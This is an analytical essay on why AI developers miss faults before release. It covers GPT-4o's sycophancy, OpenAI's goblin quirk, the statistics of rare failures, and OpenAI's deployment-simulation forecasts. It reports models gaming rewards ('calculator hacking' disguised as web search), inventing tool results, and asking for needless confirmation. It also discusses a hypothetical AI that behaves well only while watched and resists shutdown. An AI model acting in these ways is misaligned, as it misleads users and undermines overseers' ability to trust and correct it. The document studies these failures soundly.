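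Critics blame the missing sycophancy test on a lack of effort. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was harsher in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He called sycophancy one of the most likely failures and "not that hard to make a test for", and complained that OpenAI had then ignored its own experts. The programmer Simon Willison considered ignoring the experts the biggest mistake. A Georgetown Law brief noted that the episode came in a year when OpenAI lost many safety researchers and reportedly cut its testing time. That may be relevant, but the brief doesn't show that a larger staff would have added a test for sycophancy.

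Lambert, a researcher who writes about how developers train language models, was more sympathetic. He estimated that OpenAI checks roughly a hundred or more signals before a release, and nearly all of them looked good. He argued that engineers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that many new models feel a little strange without turning out to be bad. He thought OpenAI had no measurement that showed the problem. He also pointed out that memory makes ChatGPT behave differently for each user, and that inventing enough test users to cover normal use is "almost impossible".

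Another defence is that nobody can test for everything. Mowshowitz himself asked, "What about any other failure mode that isn't specifically tested for?" He wanted OpenAI to hold a large brainstorming session about what might go wrong next and write a test for everything in the Model Spec. But the Model Spec is long, and even testing every line would cover only the faults its writers had thought of. OpenAI similarly wrote in its post-mortem that its evaluations "won't catch everything".

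This defence is weak for sycophancy. A developer can ask what a particular change might make worse without listing every possible fault. OpenAI was about to reward its model for pleasing users, and researchers had warned since 2023 that such rewards can encourage flattery. Lambert similarly criticised OpenAI for complicating its training faster than it extended its evaluations. If OpenAI had required a test for the fault each new reward was most likely to cause, it would probably have tested for sycophancy.

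Adler also raised the harder question of what a test for sycophancy would have shown. An existing test might have missed part of the fault. Sharma and colleagues scored feedback by how much it changed with the user's stated opinion of the text, so a model that raved about every draft, whatever the user said, could do well. To catch it, OpenAI would have had to compare the new model's praise with the old model's, or with the quality of the drafts.

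The two sides agree on most of the facts. The measurement explanation is right that running more of OpenAI's existing tests would not have caught the fault. But OpenAI chose what its release process covered, and it didn't include a test for this risk even though it had discussed it. The decision to overrule the testers fits the effort explanation better. OpenAI has not published a record of the same testers' past warnings, so outsiders can't judge how much weight this warning deserved.

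### Three kinds of unmeasured trait

The argument about GPT-4o is easier to settle if one separates the reasons a trait may go unmeasured. Sometimes a trait is already known and has a workable test, but the developer has left it out of the release process. This was true of sycophancy in April 2025, at least in its simpler forms, such as overpraising a user's work. Fixing this takes little work, because the developer only has to add the test and decide what score should stop a launch.

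Other traits, such as the subtler forms of sycophancy, have a name but are hard to score. Agreeing with a user is often correct, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a grading program first judge whether the user's claim was sound, then rate the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply failed only if it did not challenge a claim that needed correcting. The program agreed with human judges about 92% of the time.

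That is good enough to compare two models on a common fault, but not to find a rare one. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 2% of conversations, and the program misjudges 8% of the sycophantic conversations and 8% of the rest. Out of 1,000 conversations, it will correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 78. Somebody then has to read all 96 to find the sycophantic ones.

A single name can also cover several behaviours that need separate tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. The base models, which have only learned to predict text, all tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. But they seldom dropped their own answers when the user objected, while every model with further training as an assistant did. A developer who tests only for deference to claims in the prompt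 could miss a fault that its own later training introduced.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is even harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called measuring it particularly challenging, partly because it appeared to be rare, and said that the company was asking clinicians to comment on its definitions. A developer can't write a scoring rule until it has decided what separates a lonely person who enjoys talking to a chatbot from one the chatbot is harming.

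Finally, there are traits that nobody has named yet. A harmless example is the frequent mention of goblins by OpenAI's models, which the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation had failed, and the increases did not seem alarming.

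A few months later, staff and users noticed many more mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. The mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score responses with a goblin or gremlin higher than responses to the same problem without one.

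The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's own responses as examples for later training, so goblins from one generation could end up in the training data for the next. OpenAI found that the model used raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the same way.

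It would be unreasonable to blame OpenAI for having no goblin test before GPT-5.1, since a list of tests long enough to include goblins would have to include almost every noun. The goblins do not count as a failure of measurement under the condition set out at the start, that a person could have named the trait before release. They fit the limits explanation better. However, a developer can look for changes without knowing what they will be, for example by counting how often the old and new models use every word and asking staff to look at the largest differences. This might well have revealed the goblins, but it would be less useful for a fault that does not depend on particular words, such as giving slightly worse advice to people who sound upset.

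### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Deception, hallucination (making up facts) and problems with personality or reliability could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. For some releases, OpenAI planned an extra stage in which volunteers would try the model and give feedback. It also promised fuller release notes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

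Mowshowitz welcomed much of this but thought it didn't go far enough. He would have let the expert testers, as a group, veto a launch until someone persuaded them otherwise. He also noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, which he considered the underlying problem. In July 2025, Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

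OpenAI published sycophancy figures a week later in the system card for GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The previous A/B tests had measured only whether users were pleased, not whether the model was sycophantic.

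These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. Such training may make a model less sycophantic, or it may teach the model to flatter in ways that the scoring program does not detect. Before the fix, Adler had warned Goldman that a developer might teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". The result on real traffic makes this less likely, because real conversations are more varied than a fixed test, but the program that scored those conversations may have missed the same kinds of flattery as the one used in training.

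OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour has had at least one serious test, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In that case the company had evidence of a measured shortfall, but in April 2025 it had only the unease of some testers. The cancellation therefore does not show that OpenAI would now stop a launch because of testers' unease alone.

The goblins reflect less well on OpenAI. About six months after making the new promises, it released GPT-5.1, whose manner users found overfamiliar. The reward for goblins also came from Nerdy, one of the default personalities. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had presented a choice of several such personalities as part of the answer to sycophancy.

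Hands-on testing worked better once people knew what to look for. Staff who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI had begun training the model before it found the cause, so it added an instruction to suppress them and released the model, which was reasonable for a harmless quirk. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that outsiders soon found the instruction, which was never to mention goblins unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

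Sycophancy persists, and a developer can still miss some of it by testing under the wrong conditions. In an experiment on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user directly before the user's message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by almost seven percentage points. Long conversations that revealed somebody's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the user, while long analytical texts lowered it slightly. A developer that tests its model without information about the user will therefore underestimate how often the model agrees inappropriately when it has that information.

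## The case that no finite search can cover open-ended use

Users bring a model far more situations than any developer can try, so some faults will always appear first in use. People who favour the limits explanation think many missed failures are like the goblins in OpenAI's models, which the company could hardly have thought to test for. It could, however, have tested for sycophancy before April 2025.

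This claim has three versions of differing strength. The logical version is that passing tests never proves a model has no faults. The statistical version is that a clean test puts an upper limit on how common a fault can be, but that limit is never zero. The economic version is that each further fault costs more to find, so every developer has to stop somewhere. The logical version is certain but explains little, because it is equally true of models that never cause trouble. An explanation of a particular missed failure has to include how rare the fault was and how much it would have cost to find.

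### Passing tests never proves the absence of faults

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a computer at his university that could multiply any two 27-bit numbers (whole numbers up to about 134 million). Testing every pair would take more than 10,000 years, because there are about 18 quadrillion pairs and each multiplication takes some tens of microseconds. Testers can therefore try only a tiny share of the pairs. The computer's users will also need only a tiny share, but nobody knows in advance which. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

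A chatbot has far more possible inputs than a multiplier. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token messages is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros. Most of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

Dijkstra's conclusion has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a program correct by trying every input if there are few enough. A lecture slide from the University of Washington calls Dijkstra's remark accurate "but largely immaterial", because people test software to gain confidence in it. AI developers need that confidence too. They can manage without proof that a chatbot will never insult anyone, but they need to know whether it will do so once a year or a thousand times a day.

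Some mathematical results seem to settle the matter. The best known is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Later results extended this to almost any question about what programs do. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers what the halting problem means for people who look for security flaws.

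These theorems are less relevant to testing AI than they seem. They rule out a method that gives the right answer for every program, including programs with unlimited memory, whereas a developer has to check only one model. If the model's internal numbers are fixed and its input has a maximum length, the number of possible inputs is finite, as with Dijkstra's multiplier. Testing them all is impractical, but no theorem rules it out. A model that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to the conditions Turing assumed, but even then his theorem can't be used to estimate how often the model will fail.

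### How much a clean test shows

The statistical version does say something about how often. Suppose a fault occurs in each conversation with probability p, independently of what happens in other conversations. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in n conversations is therefore:

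1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose a developer tests n conversations and finds nothing wrong. To work out how common the fault might still be, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

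In a hypothetical example, a test of a million conversations finds no failures, so the upper bound on the failure rate is three per million. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, up to 300 failures a day would be consistent with that result. A test ten times as large that also found no failures would reduce the figure to 30, but no finite test would reduce it to zero.

The same arithmetic gives the size of test needed to find a fault of a given rarity. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of containing it. For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 30 million conversations. The developer can therefore run a million tests and see nothing wrong, yet users will meet the fault about ten times a day from the first day of release.

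| How often the fault occurs | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected cases per day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 |

A small test can find a common fault, so rarity does not excuse developers who miss one. If a fault occurs in 1% of conversations, 300 conversations have a 95% chance of showing it at least once, and a tester could run that many in a morning. GPT-4o's flattery was probably at least this common, judging by how readily ordinary requests produced it.

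Even 30 million conversations may be affordable. If each one costs one cent to generate and mark, the test costs $300,000. Recognising the fault is harder, because even a marking program that wrongly flags one good conversation in a thousand will produce about 30,000 false alarms along with about three real cases.

### What engineers learned about very rare failures

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. For some critical equipment on civil aircraft, the rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this requirement is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

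In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate that kind of reliability by testing. If software has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

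Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a test that finds no failures. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the person knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without failing, it must already have run for a billion. Somebody with good reason to trust the program beforehand could be more confident. But in one of their examples, a person can conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the program will probably last a million hours only if they believed roughly that before the test began.

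Engineers have tried to get round the problem by combining several programs. Separate teams write three versions, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, each once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. An AI developer who adds a safety filter to a model should therefore be wary of multiplying their failure rates, because a strange request that makes the model fail may make the filter fail too.

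These results apply only partly to chatbots. Few uses of a chatbot require one failure in a billion hours, and AI developers can test much faster than aircraft engineers can. Butler and Finelli were writing about fault-tolerant systems so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. They also allow an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives only one input a month, and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reach the same standard of reliability. A developer that can run thousands of copies of its model at once is closer to this exception than an aircraft maker is. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

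Littlewood and Strigini never claimed that there was a fixed limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that faster, cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But more computing only shifts the doubt to whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that judges the results is reliable. The second doubt is much more serious for chatbots, because flight software has a specification to check its output against, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a reply to a grieving user was kind or patronising.

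### Why each further fault costs more

In the economic version of the argument, testing brings diminishing returns because testers tend to find the common faults first. Once those are fixed, the remaining faults are rarer, so the next one takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

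A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to run the program for a long time again to be sure the repair worked. This is especially troublesome with language models. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by correcting one line, but retraining a model to remove one behavior may also change others.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the effort rises. Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating huge numbers of partly random inputs and feeding them to it, usually to make it crash. They ran two popular fuzzing tools on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate what more machines would achieve, they rescaled the times in their data, which assumes that the machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead.

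They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time it takes to find a known set of bugs again. However, finding each additional new bug in the same period may require another doubling. In their hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It switches to 2.5 million and finds five more in a month. After Google has fixed those, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most another five.

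A few bugs are very common and a great many are very rare, so finding the rare ones takes far more testing. Suppose a chatbot has ten faults. The most common occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, and each of the others is half as common as the one before. A developer needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the most common fault, but about 1.5 million for the rarest. Böhme and Falk acknowledge that the pattern would be different if all the faults were equally common. The faults of language models may not follow the same distribution as crashes in ordinary software, though it would be surprising if they were all about equally rare.

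The rising cost of finding flaws does not determine when a developer should stop testing. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of more fuzzing with the cost of dealing with security flaws after release. On that reasoning, a company should stop testing when the next flaw would cost more to find than to patch. But the company's costs are only part of the harm. If a chatbot encourages someone to give up a necessary medicine, the developer may be able to patch the flaw cheaply, but much too late to help that patient. More testing may therefore still be worthwhile for users well after it stops saving the company money.

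### Where real use differs from a random sample

The rule of three assumes that the developer draws its test conversations at random from the mix that users will bring and that this mix doesn't change, but neither assumption is true of a popular chatbot.

Some users look for faults on purpose. A fault that occurs once in 10 million ordinary conversations may take a determined person one evening to find, and if she posts the method online, thousands of others can repeat it the next day, so the fault is no longer rare. The developer's own attackers will find some of these faults first, but not necessarily the same ones. *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Black-Box Mutational Fuzzing* (2016), which analysed 60,000 fuzzing runs and 363 distinct bugs, offers a statistical model of why software companies and hackers are likely to find different flaws. Most flaws are hard to find, so which ones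 a given person finds is partly luck.

Long interactions add to the problem, because what a model does can depend on everything that came before. Suppose, crudely, that users send only 20 kinds of message. A conversation of ten messages can then take more than 10 trillion courses. Small risks also add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete a task of 1,000 steps without error only about 37% of the time. Dijkstra did a similar calculation for large programs, which are correct only if all their parts are.

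Finally, some uses begin only after release, so no number of tests based on past conversations can include them. Littlewood and Strigini noted a version of this problem in ordinary software. How reliable a program seems varies considerably from one user to another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Sampling arithmetic therefore overstates how certain developers can be. An upper bound of three failures per million applies only to conversations like those in the test. If users are cleverer, more persistent or otherwise different from the people the developer had in mind, the true rate can be far higher.

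### When the fault is not in the model

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make a more radical argument in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They say that a model's safety depends largely on where and how people use it, so, with a few exceptions, examining the model alone can't show whether it is safe.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are on a certain web page. The harm is in the web page, which is not part of the model's input. Because a marketing department might ask for an almost identical message, the model could refuse every phishing request only by refusing to write emails.

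If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no search through the model's replies, however large, can find misuse of this kind. A tester could read every email the model will ever write and find nothing wrong with any of them. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be placed elsewhere, such as in the filters that scan incoming email. They still want people to attack models before release, but mainly for early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

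Traditional safety engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025). For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the safety of advanced AI models typically considers questions beyond any particular application, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

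Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to work on the model and sometimes on the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should never produce whatever the purpose, and say that their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. These limits matter for judging missed failures, because anyone who read the worst replies from Bing's chatbot or GPT-4o could see that something was wrong. Their developers therefore cannot say that the fault lay outside the model.

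### Searching in the right places

Testers can target particular kinds of conversation, even when there are far too many possible conversations to try them all. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one in 100 conversations about stopping an epilepsy drug, and such conversations make up one in 100,000 of the total. The fault then occurs in one in 10 million conversations overall, so a developer who samples ordinary use needs about 30 million to have a good chance of finding it. A tester who writes conversations about stopping an epilepsy drug needs only about 300.

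Several security researchers who discussed Böhme and Falk's results online argued for better testing methods. One wrote that better ways of varying the inputs can reduce the cost of finding a bug "by orders of magnitude". Böhme and Falk agreed that testers who have stopped finding bugs need smarter methods, not just more machines.

But the tester needs a reason to choose epilepsy drugs. If doctors had already warned that chatbots give bad advice about them, the missed failure belongs under the measurement explanation, however rare it was overall. If nobody had any reason to test for this, the limits explanation is more plausible. Deciding between the two therefore requires knowing both how rare the fault was overall and how rare it was in the kind of conversation a sensible tester would have tried.

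A developer can also reduce what it has to search. When Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session, it removed most of the long conversations in which the chatbot had gone wrong. Engineers do the same when they allow a self-driving car to operate only in certain weather. But people want a general assistant because they can use it for almost anything, so such limits make it less useful.

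### Proofs and inspection

Dijkstra thought it pointless to test his multiplier as a black box, so he wanted engineers to look inside. Someone who understands how the circuits carry digits from one column to the next can show that they will work for all 18 quadrillion pairs without trying them. A proof about a model could likewise cover an entire class of inputs, including ones no tester would think of.

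Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with relying on proofs. People and programs make mistakes in them, although better techniques can greatly reduce these errors. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Even writing the description is difficult when the product is a language model. An engineer might prove that small changes to a certain input will not alter a model's answer, but to prove that a model never flatters anyone, she would first need a mathematical definition of flattery.

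Inspecting a model's internals might help, though it would not be proof. If researchers could find the part of the network that makes a model defer to users, they could check whether it was active across many topics instead of testing each topic separately. They would still need to show that they had found all the relevant parts and that those parts work the same way in unfamiliar situations. Developers cannot yet show this for a whole model.

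### Staged release

If some faults appear only in use, the obvious response is to start with limited use. Strigini and Fenton (1996) wrote in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into operation. Littlewood and Strigini later described the alternative of accepting less demanding requirements at the start of a system's working life. They considered this a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and thought people should make it openly instead of claiming more from their tests than the evidence supports.

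Staged release can be a powerful way to find rare faults. If a chatbot will have 100 million conversations a day at full release, releasing it first to 1% of users will produce a million a day. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations will then have a 95% chance of appearing at least once within 30 days. Unlike test prompts, these conversations come from people using the chatbot for their own purposes, including some that nobody expected.

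Somebody still has to notice the fault. Three bad replies among 30 million are easy to miss, and people who like a flattering reply will not report it. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse, though, is much easier to detect afterward than to prevent, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each by itself. They add that companies have disclosed too little for outsiders to know how well this works.

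A developer that relies on staged release also concedes something to the limits explanation, because it accepts that testing will miss some faults and that a few users will encounter them first. This is reasonable when the likely harm is an odd remark about goblins. It is much harder to defend when a single failure could kill somebody, or when the developer can't withdraw the model. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

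### Failures that allow no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make an extreme version of this objection about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Whatever developers learn must then hold for AI that is strong enough to do so, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

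They compare this with deciding whether to make a colleague, Bob, the dictator of a country. One could first make him the pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him, so his good behaviour would prove little. An AI may similarly behave well while it has no real chance of seizing power, whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. The developers might try to fool it into thinking it has such a chance, but an AI they can fool is not the one they are worried about.

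Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (2026) uses space probes to explain why a plan for correcting mistakes does not solve the problem. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could update its software by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have undone the error. A developer that intends to shut down or retrain a misbehaving AI faces a similar risk, because the AI might prevent the shutdown or retraining.

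His other example, the Mars Observer, shows how test conditions can differ from real use in important ways. NASA lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up during the 11-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the parts in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that statistical guarantees no longer hold under such conditions. That includes the rule of three, which requires the test cases to come from the same distribution as the real ones.

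Critics question whether AI has a single point beyond which mistakes are fatal. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that the book dwells on accidents and never mentions the many reactors that worked and spacecraft that returned safely. It also argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest one hidden threshold. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. For instance, developers might learn a lot from a series of systems, each only slightly more capable than the last.

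Someone replied beneath the non-review that gradual progress does not remove the need to generalise from conditions in which people can learn from failures to conditions in which a failure kills them. This seems right, but it leaves open how hard that generalisation will be. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described the disagreement as quantitative, since both sides accept that there will be a first critical try but differ over how much people will have learned from earlier experiments by then.

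The argument cannot explain the failures of Bing Chat or GPT-4o, which their developers corrected within days. But it weakens the case for relying on staged release as models become more capable. A developer can give a new chatbot to 1% of its users and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but this only helps if the developer can still withdraw it after the first serious failure.

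## Does more or better testing find what was missed?

If no practical search could have found a fault, a larger or better search should miss it too. Researchers can check this for some missed failures by trying a new method on the model that failed, or by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether testers find it. Each fault found this way is a case the limits explanation does not cover, at least from the time when a developer could have afforded the method.

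### Replaying real conversations

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's work on what Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, a five-step method for replaying old conversations with a new model.

Testers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. The new model then answers each one, given the earlier messages in that conversation. If somebody spent six messages planning a trip before asking about visas, the model gets those messages too.

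In the third step, an automated auditor reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Testers add anything important to their list, write instructions that a grading program uses to detect each fault, and count how often each one occurs. If the program finds a fault in 30 of 200,000 replies, the forecast for real use is 15 per 100,000. After the release, the testers run the same program on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with their forecasts.

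Few other tests include that last step. A benchmark score isn't a prediction about use, so nothing that happens after release can prove it wrong. A developer that publishes its forecasts lets outsiders see how often they fail.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), and tested forecasts for the last three. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards. They registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts the day after its release was announced and revised them in April, when the model was already in use but before anyone on the team had looked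 at the outcomes.

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model's answer or what the model would do next. In early experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

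### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's existing tests for disallowed content use real prompts that earlier models handled badly. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with the simulation on the nine categories that both covered. When the real rate of a fault rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the existing tests in 7. Three of the existing tests' six misses were on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore couldn't predict a rise or a fall. The gap was narrower across all 27 changes, including the small ones, with the simulation correct on 20 and the existing tests on 16.

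The simulation also predicts how often a fault will occur. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

A forecaster can also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had preregistered a comparison between this assumption and the simulation, meaning they publicly committed to the comparison before seeing the outcomes. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of faults they later counted. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three. The preregistered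 test therefore did not support the simulation.

The result had looked better before Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake. Someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was, and the p-value with that figure was 0.20. The team reported the error themselves, along with another that had weakened the existing tests. After both corrections, the simulation still gave better rates than the existing tests in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, but the team doesn't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

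They attribute the poor result partly to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made a prediction of "no change" hard to beat. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than "no change" in eight. This defence is weaker than it seems, because assuming no change is bound to do badly wherever the rate changed a lot, and a developer does not know beforehand which categories those will be. On the other hand, a developer that always assumes no change will never get a warning. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

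| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

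The method was most accurate in the first row, where false claims about tools became three times as common and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Replies that encouraged emotional dependence became about two and a half times as common, but the simulation had predicted a slight fall.

OpenAI had published an early version of these forecasts when it released the model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) called them an additional signal that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehaviour. By the later count, five of the 20 categories had more than doubled, though even the most frequent of the five occurred in only about one reply in 480. OpenAI never said how large an increase would be "very significant", so nobody can say whether the prediction failed.

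### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had a browser tool for searching the web. It sometimes used the tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Presenting a sum as a search does little damage, but a user who sees that the model has "searched" may trust an answer that no source supports.

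OpenAI wasn't tracking this behaviour when it released GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated the release using conversations from GPT-5, and their automated auditor found the fault. OpenAI would have found it before launch if it had run the simulation then. The old conversations supplied the situations and the auditor searched for anything unfamiliar, so nobody needed to think of calculators beforehand.

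Wider searching succeeded here, but on an easy case. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. It was also the only significant new misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. The researchers call the result limited evidence, and finding one common fault doesn't show how many rarer ones the auditor would miss.

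The case still counts against the limits explanation, since a search of practical size could find the fault. It doesn't fit the measurement explanation well either, because nobody had named the trait before the launch. That leaves too little effort as the explanation, though the method was very new. OpenAI researchers first published work on it in December 2025, a month after GPT-5.1 came out.

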